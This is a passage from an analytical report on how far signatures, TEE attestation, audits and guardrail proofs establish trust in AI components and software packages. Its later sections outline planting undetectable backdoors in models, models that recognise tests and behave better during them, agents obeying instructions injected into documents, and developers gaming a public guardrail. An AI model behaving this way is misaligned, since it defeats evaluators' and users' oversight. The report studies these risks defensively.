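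A verifier can reduce the risk by accepting fewer machines. Birkholz and colleagues suggest listing the keys of specific machines, or having an owner endorse only the machines it owns, because physical possession makes some attacks possible. A thief would then need a key from one of the listed machines. The law firm could ask the translation company for such a list, but the company could include a machine whose key it had extracted.

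*Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes proving where a machine is. The cloud provider signs a statement from a separate security chip in the server, and the verifier matches it with the TEE's report to confirm that the machine is in the provider's data centre. An attacker who had only a key extracted from a machine elsewhere would then fail the check. The proposal assumes that nobody tampered with the machine before it reached the data centre, and it requires trusting the cloud provider again.

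## Can a component prove that it passed a safety test or ran a guardrail?

Remote attestation identifies the translation program, but the law firm's agent still depends on somebody who has examined that program. Researchers have proposed that the TEE produce part of the safety evidence itself, by running a safety test or a guardrail (a separate filter that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or tool calls) and signing a record of what it ran and the result.

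### Properties instead of digests

In 2004 the computer scientists Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi and Christian Stüble proposed that a device should attest to its properties instead of its exact configuration. A verifier that checks digests has to recognise every acceptable version of a program, and it learns exactly which software the other side runs. A property such as "keeps no copy of the document" can still hold after an update that changes the digest, and it is what the law firm wants to know.

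*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the verifier receives a signed measurement, as in ordinary attestation, and compares it with a list of measurements that a trusted authority has linked to the property. The audit firm's reference values for the translation program could serve as such a list, but the firm would still have to examine every new version.

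A newer approach has the TEE compute the property, which works for anything a program can measure, such as a test score. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, give a general form for this. For a model M, a set of test data D and a score a, the TEE signs

σ = Sign("accuracy", h(M), h(D), a)

where h stands for a digest. The TEE's own measurement shows which program did the scoring. An authority has to approve the scoring program and the test data only once, and model developers can then use them on any number of models.

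The signature covers only the calculation. Duddu and colleagues give the example of differential privacy, a training method that limits what a model can reveal about any single record in its data. An attestation can confirm that a developer's training program used the method, but not that the program implemented it correctly.

### Attestable Audits

A safety test often involves two parties that don't trust each other. The company that owns a model doesn't want to hand over the weights, and the auditor doesn't want to hand over the test questions, because the company could train the model on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a three-step protocol that puts both the weights and the questions into a TEE.

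1. Preparation, which is optional. The TEE creates a key pair and attests to its software and its public key. The company checks this evidence, encrypts the model and sends it in. The TEE quantises the model and publishes a signed statement with the digests of the original and the smaller copy.
2. Audit. The auditor and a regulator have already agreed on the test code and the test data. A fresh TEE receives these from the auditor and the model from the company, all encrypted. It runs the test code in a sandbox, so that malicious code can't interfere with the rest of the program. The TEE signs the result together with the digests of the model, code and data, and publishes the statement in a transparency log.
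3. Use. Another TEE downloads the published statements and includes them in its own attestation. The company loads its model, and the TEE stops if the model's digest differs from the audited one. When a user sends an encrypted prompt, the TEE returns the answer with a signature that links the model, the test result, the prompt and the answer.

If the translation service worked this way and mistranslated a contract, the law firm could keep the signed translation and later show a regulator which model had produced it and that model's test result.

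Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves using a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with about eight billion weights. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge; a summarising task, scored by similarity to a reference text; and ToxicChat, a set of user messages that includes attempts to get round a model's safety training. They repeated the tests on CPUs without an enclave, and on a GPU with the weights at 16 bits.

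| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary score (0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |

The enclave costs about 2.2 times as much per token as an ordinary processor and about 48 times as much as a GPU. The paper's introduction gives the GPU figure as 21.7, but according to the table, that is the ratio between an ordinary processor and the GPU ($2.61 against $0.12). A contract of 3,000 tokens would take about 27 minutes in the enclave and 15 seconds on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues attribute much of the difference to Nitro Enclaves running the model on an ordinary processor, and they expect a version on GPUs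 with confidential computing to cut the overhead to perhaps five times.

A signed score also comes from only one run. The three versions without a GPU used the same weights but scored between 48.6% and 52.6% on MMLU, because the model's output is partly random. With 500 questions, a score of 51.4% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 4.4 percentage points. If the law firm required at least 50%, it couldn't tell from this run whether the model qualified. The claim should therefore state the number of questions, much as Shaw's latency entry gives a range. The company might also repeat the audit and show only the best result. The log would reveal the other runs only if their results reached it, and whoever controls the TEE's host can cut the TEE's connection.

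The preparation step needs particular care because it lets a company test the quantised copy and then deploy the full model, on the grounds that one approximates the other. In the prototype, the 4-bit model scored 51.4% on MMLU and the 16-bit model 58.9%. The two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in at once, so quantisation may not explain the whole gap, but one copy's score clearly can't be used as the other's.

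The law firm would have to trust Amazon. It would also have to trust the auditor and regulator to have chosen sensible test questions, because it couldn't read the questions itself. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the protocol on several makers' TEEs so that each client can choose which evidence to trust, but this exposes the weights and test data if any one of the platforms fails.

The law firm most wants to know whether a contract reaches a third party. That depends on the program around the model, and the three benchmarks test only the model's answers.

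### Property cards for data, training and answers

Developers already publish model cards and similar documents for datasets, but readers have to trust their contents. Duddu and colleagues turn these into property cards, in which a TEE signs the entries. They use four small programs: one measures properties of a dataset, such as the share of women in it; one trains a model; one scores a model for accuracy, fairness or robustness; and one runs the model and signs each answer. The verifier identifies each program by its digest and has a list of the claims each may make, so the program that measures datasets can't issue a valid accuracy score.

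A TEE can't compute where data came from or whether it suits a purpose. For these claims, Duddu and colleagues rely on certificates from organisations that the verifier trusts, such as CIFAR, the Canadian research institute. A verifier could combine a certificate for a test dataset with an attested score on that dataset and an attested answer. It could then conclude that the answer came from a model that got that score on data the certifier approves. If the certifier is wrong about the data, that conclusion doesn't hold, even if every calculation is genuine.

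Laminator ran on an ordinary processor with Intel's older SGX technology, and its largest model had 14.7 million weights. It added less than 0.4% to the time for training or scoring a model. Attesting single answers added much more, between 39% and 3,955%, because signing takes about 30 milliseconds and the smallest model needed less than one millisecond to answer. Duddu and colleagues report reducing this overhead to between 17% and 117% by having the TEE attest once to an ordinary signing key and then sign each answer with that key.

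PAL*M extends the approach to language models on Intel TDX processors with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The evidence for a score includes digests of the model, the tokenizer, the test data and the result, plus the GPU's own attestation. The main difficulty was training data that doesn't fit into protected memory. The data stays on a disk, where the host could alter it at any moment. Training programs also read the records in random order, so an ordinary digest computed in that order would be different every time.

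Chantasantitam and colleagues solve this with a multiset hash, a digest that doesn't depend on order. For each record dᵢ that the program reads, the TEE computes a digest of the record together with its position i, and it multiplies all these digests:

H = h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n) (mod q)

Here q is a very large prime. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so shuffling the records doesn't change H, but altering, repeating or replacing them does. Hashing takes about 2.4 milliseconds per record, which matters little when the GPU spends far longer on each one.

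| Task | Without PAL*M | With PAL*M |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 401 minutes | 425 minutes |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258 minutes | 262 minutes |
| Quantising Llama-3.1-8B | 774 seconds | 813 seconds |
| MMLU test of Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Fifty questions to Llama-3.1-8B in one session | 227 seconds | 256 seconds |
| One attested answer from Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 seconds | 43.3 seconds |

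The training, fine-tuning and MMLU rows are for data read from disk. Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead below 11% for common operations, but they calculate it as a share of the total time, including the overhead. Compared with the time without PAL*M, the session of fifty questions took about 13% longer and the single answer took three times as long, mostly because the TEE has to hash 15 gigabytes of weights first. Both columns include the time added by running in a TEE.

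Makers of quantised and fine-tuned copies can use a trusted execution environment (TEE) to show where a copy came from. The TEE performs the quantisation or fine-tuning once and signs digests of the original model, the data and the result, while keeping the data private. The verifier relies on the hardware's key instead of an exact repetition of the work like Liu and Tsai's, so anyone with a leaked key could forge a model's whole history.

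### Proof-of-Guardrail

A full audit ties a score to one model, so a new model needs a new audit. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a narrower claim that is easier to keep up to date, namely that a particular open-source guardrail ran before an answer was sent. The proposal is aimed at developers who advertise a guardrail but skip it or use a weakened version.

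The developer puts the guardrail inside a public wrapper program, which handles everything that enters or leaves the agent, including any tool calls. The TEE measures the wrapper and the guardrail's settings as they load. The developer loads the agent afterwards, so its prompts and other private parts are not measured. When the agent answers a message x with a reply r, the TEE signs a document that contains the measurement and a digest of x and r together. The user computes the expected measurement from the public source code and compares it with the signed one.

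Jin and colleagues tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that they connected to the messaging service Telegram. Their two guardrails were Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, and Loki, a program that checks factual claims by searching the web. They then tampered with the system, and verification failed in all 10 trials in which they changed the guardrail's code, all 100 in which they changed one byte of the signed document, and all 100 in which they changed the reply. As with Metere's forged assertions, any correct implementation would catch these changes.

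Running inside the enclave made the guardrails and replies 25% to 38% slower. Jin and colleagues report an average of 34%, although the four comparisons in their table average about 30%. A reply in the safety test took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1, signing took about 0.1 seconds, and verification took the user 5 milliseconds. The hourly price rose 18.5-fold, from $0.0104 for an ordinary machine to $0.192, because the enclave has to hold the whole guardrail system in memory.

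The attestation covers only what runs inside the enclave, and in this experiment both the agent's model and the guardrail model ran outside it. An outside provider ran the agent's model, GPT-5.1, and the wrapper reached Llama Guard through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. The attestation therefore establishes that the measured code sent each message to OpenRouter and acted on the reply, but not that Llama Guard produced the reply. The wrapper can check that it has connected to the genuine service, and Jin and colleagues leave the user to decide whether to trust that service. Running the guardrail model inside a TEE with a GPU would close this gap for the guardrail, at a higher price.

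The guardrail is public, so a dishonest developer can also privately search for harmful replies that it lets through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users and still presents a valid proof. The developer also passes messages between user and agent, so it could ask the same question many times and forward the reply it prefers, with that reply's genuine proof. If the private agent can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private part to text that can't execute, such as prompts, and warn developers not to advertise the proof as evidence of safety.

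For the law firm, a suitable guardrail would be a filter that blocks outgoing connections. Proof that the filter ran would be useful if the wrapper controlled every connection, which someone can verify by reading the wrapper's public code.

### Attested checks of program code

A checker can establish some properties of a program from how it is built, without running it. *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* (McCann, 2026), a preprint from the company Mashin, applies this to executors, the small programs that carry out single steps of an agent's work. An executor should only return a list of requested actions, which a central program checks against the rules and performs. It should never contact the network or change a file itself.

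Reading ordinary source code isn't enough to enforce this, because a hostile executor can assemble the name of a networking module from harmless fragments while it runs. Rice's theorem also implies that no method can correctly decide for every program whether it will do so.

McCann therefore compiles executors to WebAssembly, a portable program format in which a module can call only the outside functions on its import list. A checker compares this list with an approved list. One approved function, for example, records a request to fetch a web page without fetching it. If every import is approved, a certifier signs the digests of the program and of the check. Before running the executor, the receiving system verifies the signature and then reads the import list itself. This took about 50 microseconds for the two larger programs in McCann's tests (the abstract gives 39 to 42).

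The repeated check makes the receiver less dependent on the certifier. McCann warns that someone who stole the certifier's key could sign any program as pure, but the receiver's own comparison would still reject a program with an unapproved import. The safety of the approved list is still only an assertion. Somebody has to review the code of every function on it, and a function that secretly sent data out would undermine all the certificates. The receiver also has to trust the software that runs WebAssembly. An executor can pass every check and still put a client's secrets into the web address of a request, so the central program has to detect this.

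McCann also proposes a record to send to other organisations, which he calls remote attestation. The system that ran the executor signs the certificate, the import check and a description of its own software, using an ordinary key rather than a hardware key that attests to the loaded code. He writes that the recipient need not trust that system individually, yet verification starts by looking up the system's key among those the recipient already trusts. The record doesn't include the program file, so the recipient can repeat the import check only if it gets the file separately. Even then, the recipient has only the other organisation's claim that this program was the one that ran.

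### Signed records of individual actions

A signed action record describes what an agent did, whereas tests and code checks take place before the work. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026), a preprint from the company AlphaBitCore, describes a system that splits acting and recording among separate components. The agent's planner proposes an action, and a gateway allows or denies it under a contract that states what the agent may do and until when. An effector carries out allowed actions, and a recorder signs each event together with the digest of the previous one, so that nobody can alter or remove an event unnoticed.

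A validator then computes five things from the record:

- a valid contract authorised the whole run;
- the gateway allowed each action that had an effect, within the contract's limits;
- nothing in the record shows an effect following a denial;
- the signatures and links are intact and in order;
- the digests of the recorded inputs and settings match those declared for a replay.

Rhodes and Kang are unusually explicit about what the validator can't compute. They assume that the gateway and recorder are honest and bound the chance that a false record passes as follows:

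P(false record accepted) ≤ P(broken cryptography) + ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃

ε₁ is the chance that an action never reached the record, ε₂ that the agent used an undeclared input, and ε₃ that the recorder's clock malfunctioned. Cryptography makes the bound's first term negligible, but these three depend on how well the operator runs its systems, and signatures don't reduce them. The translation company's nightly backup would fall under ε₁. If the backup program has its own password for the storage server, it can copy every contract without creating an event, and the validator will accept the record. As a remedy, Rhodes and Kang propose that only the effector should hold credentials for making changes, and that it should wait for the recorder's confirmation before each one.

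On a single machine, the system added about 2.7 milliseconds per run, an overhead of 66% for a minimal task lasting 4.1 milliseconds and 4.4% for a batch of fifty parallel tasks. Rhodes and Kang ran 10,000 trials of each attack that bypassed the gateway or altered events. The validator rejected all the resulting records and accepted all the untouched ones. A valid record shows that the agent kept to its contract, but the contract may permit harmful actions.

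An approval also has to refer to the right action, which is hard when one action can take many forms. An agent can publish code by typing a command, hiding the command inside another one, or calling a tool. *CAVA* (Wang, 2026), a preprint from Ond Holdings, translates each form into the same short description, with fields such as the tool, the operation, the systems it touches, the target and whether it can be undone. A digest of this description becomes the action's fingerprint, and approvals, receipts and optional signatures refer to it. CAVA tries to put an action's meaning into a fixed form, as MCPS does with the text of a definition before signing.

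Wang reports that fingerprints stayed stable across rewritten actions in the company's own benchmark of 96 scenarios and 384 variants, while rules based on the raw text or its first word failed. Anyone can recompute a fingerprint from the description, but the description is the parser's interpretation of what happened, and the company keeps its production parsers private. An outside verifier would therefore have to trust that "upload file" was the right reading of a particular command.

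### Zero-knowledge proofs

A claim that relies on a TEE can't be trusted if somebody extracts the hardware's signing key, as TEE.fail did. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on a hardware key. It is a mathematical proof that a stated calculation gave a stated result, and the verifier can check it without seeing secret inputs such as the weights. A company could prove that the model with digest h(M) got score a on the data with digest h(D), which is what a TEE signs under Laminator. The verifier would not have to trust Intel, AMD or Amazon, but would still rely on standard cryptographic assumptions and on the software that translates the calculation into a provable form.

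The obstacle is the time it takes to produce the proof. Duddu and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which training logistic regression, a simple statistical model, for one pass over 262,144 records and proving that pass took 72 seconds. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite a 2024 result of about 15 minutes for one training step of VGG11, an image model roughly a thousandth the size of Llama-3.1-8B. At that rate, 1,000 steps would take more than ten days. By contrast, Laminator's attestation added 1.2 seconds to a complete five-hour training run of VGG11.

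These proofs have been getting faster, so figures from 2023 and 2024 probably overstate today's gap. In January 2026, though, Chantasantitam and colleagues considered the overhead an obstacle to practical use. Proofs also exist for single answers from language models, which need far less computation than training. Schnabl and colleagues describe one such system, zkML, as orders of magnitude slower than their own enclave-based approach, which itself managed fewer than two tokens per second.

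A proof also gives the law firm less privacy than a TEE would. It can hide the translation company's weights from the firm, but the company has to read the contract to translate it and produce the proof. A TEE can keep the contract from the company's staff. Both methods leave the same claims unproven, such as that the test data suits the purpose and that a high score means the model is safe.

Duddu and colleagues say their verifier could accept zero-knowledge proofs alongside hardware attestations. The law firm might ask for a zero-knowledge proof of a small but critical calculation, such as a filter that decides which documents may leave the building, and accept a hardware attestation for the language model, because a proof for the model would take too long.

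## What does a valid signature say about how a component will behave?

Suppose the translation service passes all the checks described so far. The audit firm's signature verifies, the weights match their publisher's manifest, and a genuine attestation report identifies the audited program. To get from the signature to a prediction of what will happen to its contracts, the law firm still has to draw five conclusions, each of which needs its own support.

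| Conclusion | What supports it | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The named issuer made this statement | The signature, and a trust root that ties the key to the issuer | A stolen key, or a certificate that an authority issued to an impostor |
| The artefact is the one the issuer signed | A matching digest | Tampering before the issuer signed, which the digest then includes |
| That artefact is answering now | Remote attestation bound to the connection | A leaked attestation key, or code that arrives after the measurement |
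| It had the property when somebody tested it | A test result from a competent tester | Too few test cases, a hidden trigger, or a model that recognises the test |
| It will have the property in this use | A close match between the test and the use | New inputs, injected instructions, or other components |

Each conclusion depends on the ones above it, so their probabilities multiply. In an invented example, the three conclusions that rest on cryptography or hardware each have a probability of 0.999, and the two that rest on testing each have a probability of 0.9. All five then hold with probability 0.999³ × 0.9² ≈ 0.808. Flawless cryptography and hardware would raise this only to 0.81, while better testing that raised the other two probabilities to 0.95 would raise it to 0.90.

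Even 0.999 may be too high when the system is under attack. Ordinary software has carried signatures for decades, and attackers have regularly obtained valid ones without breaking any cryptography.

### Malware with valid signatures

Windows shows users the name of a program's publisher if the program has a valid signature and warns them if it doesn't, so malware authors want signatures. *Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, 2017) was the first systematic study of how they get them. It used 1,053,114 signed malicious files, the earliest from 2003, and found 72 certificates whose private keys had probably been stolen. Eight of the publishers confirmed this, and five of those eight had been unaware of the theft. Certificate authorities had issued another 27 certificates to people impersonating real companies.

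One malware family infected developers' computers and copied itself into programs there before the developers signed them. It could spread from 180 of these computers to 93,016 others. Every infected file's digest matched the signed digest, because the developers had signed the infected files.

Malware authors later relied less on stealing code-signing certificates. *Issued for Abuse* (Kozák, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) identified four leading sellers of these certificates and concluded that by 2017 malware authors got them mainly from the underground market.

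*Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,216,113 signed malicious files. About 1.33 million were malware and the rest were unwanted programs such as adware. Of the malware, 82% had signatures that Windows couldn't recognise or that didn't match the file, often because the attacker had copied them from another program. But 228,206 samples had certificates from public certificate authorities, and 91,346 of these still passed Windows' verification, including its revocation check, when tested.

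The researchers also gathered 15,190,141 harmless signed programs to estimate each authority's market share. They collected the two sets separately, so comparing their sizes doesn't show how likely a validly signed program is to be malicious. However, the malware that still passes verification shows that ordinary criminals can get valid signatures.

Microsoft (2026) described a group it calls Fox Tempest, which ran a website where customers paid thousands of dollars to have malware signed with a genuine signature. Fox Tempest created more than a thousand certificates through Microsoft's own signing service, which checks applicants' identities and issues certificates valid for only 72 hours. The group very likely passed the identity check with stolen identities from the United States and Canada. One customer used Fox Tempest to sign fake Microsoft Teams installers, which opened a way into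 victims' computers and in some cases led to ransomware.

A short validity period limits what a thief can do with one stolen certificate, but it did little against a group that could keep requesting new ones.

### Malicious packages with valid provenance

A publisher's signature identifies the signer, while build provenance also records how the software was made. The SLSA framework (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines levels of assurance for these records. On the software registry npm, a provenance statement lists the source repository, the automated job that built the package and the machine that ran the job. Sigstore's certificate authority certifies the signer's identity.

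On 11 May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of TanStack, a popular set of JavaScript libraries, with valid provenance. SLSA (2026) explains how they did it.

1. One of the project's automated jobs ran code from outside contributors with the project's own privileges. The attacker proposed a change and so got code to run there.
2. That code planted altered files in a cache, a store of reusable files that the release job would later load.
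3. When the release job ran, the planted code read a login token from the machine's memory. It used the token to publish to npm and to obtain signatures through Sigstore.

The attackers compromised 84 package files across 42 TanStack packages, and the malware spread to more than 170 packages in all, including some from Mistral AI and UiPath. According to InfoQ (2026), the attackers published the TanStack releases within six minutes, and the malware stole passwords and keys for cloud services and developer accounts. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was among the victims (Grafana Labs, 2026).

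The provenance accurately named TanStack's repository, its normal release job and GitHub's build machines, so a user who compared all three with the expected values would have accepted the packages.

The security company StepSecurity, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* (2026), said the TanStack packages had provenance at SLSA's Build Level 3. SLSA disputes this. npm's provenance reaches Build Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and authenticated records. Build Level 3 also requires isolation, so that one build can't alter another's cache or reach the signing secrets. A build service that met Level 3 would have blocked this attack, but it would still guarantee only that it had faithfully built the package from the source code it was given.

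An attack on Red Hat less than three weeks later shows why that matters. According to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), an attacker took over a GitHub account through a malicious code editor extension and used the account to insert malicious code on 29 May. Red Hat found 32 compromised npm packages, none of which had gone into its products. Upwind's *Miasma* reports that the attacker bypassed code review and that the malicious releases had valid SLSA provenance. Isolation between builds probably wouldn't have helped, because the build started from a repository that already contained the malicious code.

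SLSA recommends having independent parties rebuild packages from the same source and compare the results, much as Liu and Tsai repeated the quantisation of models. A clean rebuild would have exposed the TanStack packages, but it would have reproduced the malicious code in Red Hat's. For cases like Red Hat's, SLSA has separate records of whether somebody reviewed a change to the source, and users can refuse packages that lack them.

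### Rare failures and hidden triggers

Suppose, then, that the law firm has the right program from the right company, with nothing inserted along the way. It still needs to know whether the audit firm's test would have found a problem. If an auditor sends n documents through the service and sees no leak, the leak rate p could still be as high as the value at which a clean result has a 5% chance:

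(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 clean documents, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the leak rate is no higher than about 0.1%. At that rate, a service that handles 10,000 documents a day could still leak ten of them. The calculation assumes that the test documents resemble those the service receives, and that nobody deliberately picks documents that cause leaks.

A dishonest model developer can choose them. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, showed how to put a backdoor into any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Their method uses digital signatures:

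1. The developer creates a pair of signing keys and builds the public key into the model.
2. For each input, the altered model treats one part as a message m and another as a signature σ.
3. If σ is a valid signature on m, the model gives the answer the developer wants. Otherwise it gives the original model's answer.

Without the private key, a tester has practically no chance of producing a valid pair. A signature scheme of ordinary strength (128 bits) would require around 2¹²⁸ attempts, which would take about 10²² years at a billion attempts per second. The paper proves that no efficient test that only sends inputs and reads answers can tell the altered model from the original. Someone who sees one triggering input also can't use it to make another.

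A tester who can read the weights may do better, since this construction isn't obviously hidden from inspection. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) shows how to hide a backdoor from such a tester by obfuscating the network, which means rewriting it so that it computes the same answers but its inner workings reveal nothing useful. In a simple version, the trigger is one secret value, so anyone who saw it could reuse it. Adding signatures prevents this. The proof relies on strong cryptographic assumptions and covers networks that the developer has deliberately obfuscated, so it doesn't show that a backdoor could be hidden equally well in weights published in the usual form.

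The two papers show that a good test score can't establish trust in a model whose developer may be dishonest. Running the test inside a TEE wouldn't change this, because a backdoored model's good score would be genuine. Neither paper is evidence that any model in use contains such a backdoor.

### Models that recognise a test

A component can also pass a test by behaving differently during it. In 2015 it became public that Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced emissions properly only during the test. An AI component could do the same if its developer designed it to, or if training happened to reward good behaviour on inputs that look like tests.

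The effect on a test score is easy to calculate. Suppose a translation model mishandles confidential text at a rate r when its input looks like real work, and never when the input looks like a test. If it recognises a fraction d of the test inputs and mistakes a fraction f of real ones for tests, then

measured failure rate = r(1 − d)
failure rate in use = r(1 − f)

With r = 10%, d = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the auditor measures 1% while clients experience 9%. Adding test questions of the same kind makes the 1% estimate more precise but no closer to 9%.

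A language model can recognise a test only from its input, but standard benchmarks have recognisable formats, such as numbered multiple-choice questions. The Attestable Audits protocol keeps the questions secret, which prevents a company from training on them but doesn't hide the format. The program around the model can also use other clues, such as the sender's address and the time of day. Auditors can make tests harder to recognise by sending old contracts through the live service from an ordinary customer account. The law firm would then want the claim to include how the auditor disguised the test, since the score alone doesn't show this.

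### New inputs under the same measurement

A claim such as "does not disclose documents" covers every request, document and memory that can reach an agent after it is measured, but even an honest test covers only some of them.

According to *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a credential that establishes what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do, because the same weights can produce different outputs from identical inputs. Attackers can also inject instructions into an agent's prompt or misuse its tools without changing the model. The paper says the most mature kind of identity credential, which platforms issue to running programs, authenticates "the container and not the content". An agent that obeys instructions hidden in a contract therefore keeps its credential, test score and valid attestation.

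Otsuka and colleagues conclude that more engineering alone can't close the gaps. That seems right for any property that depends on how a model responds to text, but it is too pessimistic about properties that other software enforces. If a firewall inside the measured program blocks every outgoing connection except the client's, an injected instruction to email a stranger will fail no matter what the model outputs. The auditor can then examine a few hundred lines of firewall rules instead of trying to foresee every sentence a contract might contain. The instruction could still spoil the translation, because a firewall can't check whether a translation is faithful.

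### Properties that don't survive combination

A claim about one component can also stay true while the system it joins becomes unsafe. Suppose a translation service is accurately described as returning documents only to the client's agent, and a separate summarising tool is accurately described as posting whatever it receives to a shared project page. If the law firm's agent passes a translated contract to the summariser, everyone with access to the page can read it.

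The TanStack attack used this kind of combination. The release job shared a cache with another job that ran strangers' code, so the attacker didn't need to rewrite the release job. Reviewing only the release job's instructions would not have revealed the connection between the two jobs.

Failure rates combine more predictably, but only if each component's rate still holds in the combined system. If each of five components fails in at most 1% of cases, at least one fails in at most 5% of cases, whether or not the failures are related. But the 1% figures came from tests of each component by itself. In the combined system, the second component receives the first one's output, which may differ greatly from its test inputs. A poor translation, for example, could raise the error rate of a tool that extracts payment dates well above the rate its supplier measured on text by native speakers. Conditional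 safety certificates address part of this problem, but only for combinations that their designers foresaw.

### A worked example: how much does a guardrail remove?

Proof-of-Guardrail attests that a public filter handled an answer, which makes it possible to measure the difference between the filter running and the filter working. Jin and colleagues report that Llama Guard 3, one of the filters in their experiment, caught 54% of the unsafe messages in a set of chat messages and correctly passed 89% of the safe ones. Suppose a service produces 10,000 answers, 5% of them are unsafe, and the filter does equally well on them.

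| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 270 | 230 | 500 |
| Safe answers | 1,045 | 8,455 | 9,500 |
| All answers | 1,315 | 8,685 | 10,000 |

Of the 8,685 answers that pass the guardrail, 230 (about 2.6%) are unsafe, and each of these can carry a valid proof that the guardrail ran. The guardrail roughly halves the number of unsafe answers, but about four in five of the answers it blocks are safe.

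Passing the filter multiplies the odds that an answer is unsafe by (1 − 0.54) / 0.89 ≈ 0.52, so the share of unsafe answers among those that pass depends heavily on the share before filtering. If 1% of the answers are unsafe, about 0.5% of those that pass will be. In the researchers' test, 13% of the messages that passed were unsafe, which implies that about 22% of all the messages were. If a claim gives the 54% and 89% but not the share of unsafe answers in actual use, the client cannot work out its risk.

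The second guardrail, the fact-checking program Loki, had similar limits. Of the claims it accepted as factual, 26% were false.

These figures also apply only to a filter facing ordinary messages, not to a developer who searches for harmful answers that the public filter lets through. If all 500 unsafe answers in the example were of that kind, the filter would pass every one and still block 1,045 safe answers. Then 5.6% of the answers that reached users (500 of 8,955) would be unsafe, slightly more than with no filter.

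### What signatures still achieve

Defenders of signatures can fairly reply that a signature was never meant to predict behaviour and is useful in three other ways.

The best-supported use of a valid signature is ruling out silent substitution. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, 82% of signed malware had invalid signatures, which a correct check would have rejected. Kim and colleagues found that copying a legitimate signature onto known malware could stop 34 antivirus products from detecting it, because those products didn't check whether the signature matched the file. Provenance offers similar protection. An attacker who uploads an impostor package under a familiar name can't produce provenance from the real project's repository, so SLSA lists this as a problem that Build Level 2 solves. The TanStack attackers had to get inside the genuine release process, which is much harder than registering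 a similar name.

A signature also makes it possible to withdraw trust from everything a bad key has signed. Microsoft revoked more than a thousand of Fox Tempest's certificates. But withdrawal often comes late or never happens. Kim and colleagues estimated that 80% of abused certificates remained a threat for more than 5.6 years after they were first used to sign malware. In newer data from Zhao and colleagues, authorities had revoked only 17.56% (2,072) of the 11,797 certificates used to sign malware.

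Some abused certificates may be impossible to revoke. Windows keeps accepting a program after its certificate expires if a trusted timestamp shows the program was signed earlier. To revoke the certificate, the authority has to publish a notice signed with its own issuing key, but that key's certificate also expires. One authority told researchers that, because of this, it could no longer revoke a certificate they had reported. Of 9,725 abused and unrevoked certificates, 3,789 (38.96%) met the conditions for this problem. A successful revocation can still miss files if the authority dates it too late, because files signed before that date stay valid. This happened with 322 of 1,354 revoked certificates.

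A valid signature can still help assign responsibility. If the translation company signs a statement that no third party receives the documents, it can't later deny having made it, and the law firm can use the statement in a dispute. That gives an honest or at least identifiable company a reason to be careful. It does little to deter somebody who signs under another company's name, and the signature can initially implicate the victim, as it did with TanStack. In that case, accurate provenance did identify the compromised release job. Both runs that published the malicious packages had ended with the status "failure", and SLSA suggests that an alert on failed runs that publish packages would have shortened the attack by hours.

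### Proved, measured and asserted claims

In practice, the law firm needs to know how much of any claim somebody can check. A proof here always depends on a stated assumption about keys, hardware or software. A measurement supports a claim for the cases tested, with a margin of error. An assertion rests on the judgement or honesty of whoever makes it. Signing it identifies the issuer but adds no evidence that the assertion is true.

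One claim can combine parts that are proven, measured or only asserted. A TEE can prove that a program calculated a score, but the score is only a measurement of the model. "No network access" is provable for a single program if someone can list its possible connections, as with the import check in certified purity. "No third party receives the documents" also covers the operator's staff, backups and subcontractors, so most of it remains an assertion.

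| Claim | Status | Evidence | What the client still has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin: "the audit firm issued this statement" | Proved | Signature, certificate and trust root | Nobody stole the key or deceived the certificate authority |
| Version: "program 3.2 is answering" | Proved | Attestation report with the program's digest | The hardware's key is still secret, and nothing important loads later |
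| "This program has no network access" | Proved for that program | Import check, or measured rules that block connections | The software that enforces the limit works, and no other component sends the data on |
| "No third party receives the documents" | Mostly asserted | Audit of the company, plus proof for individual programs | Staff, backups and subcontractors behave as the company states |
| Test score: "blocks 54% of unsafe messages" | Measured; the calculation can be proved | Test record, signed by a tester or a TEE | The test resembles the use, and nobody tuned the component to the test |
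| "Harmless" | Asserted | The issuer's judgement, perhaps informed by tests | The issuer means the same thing by the word and has considered this use |

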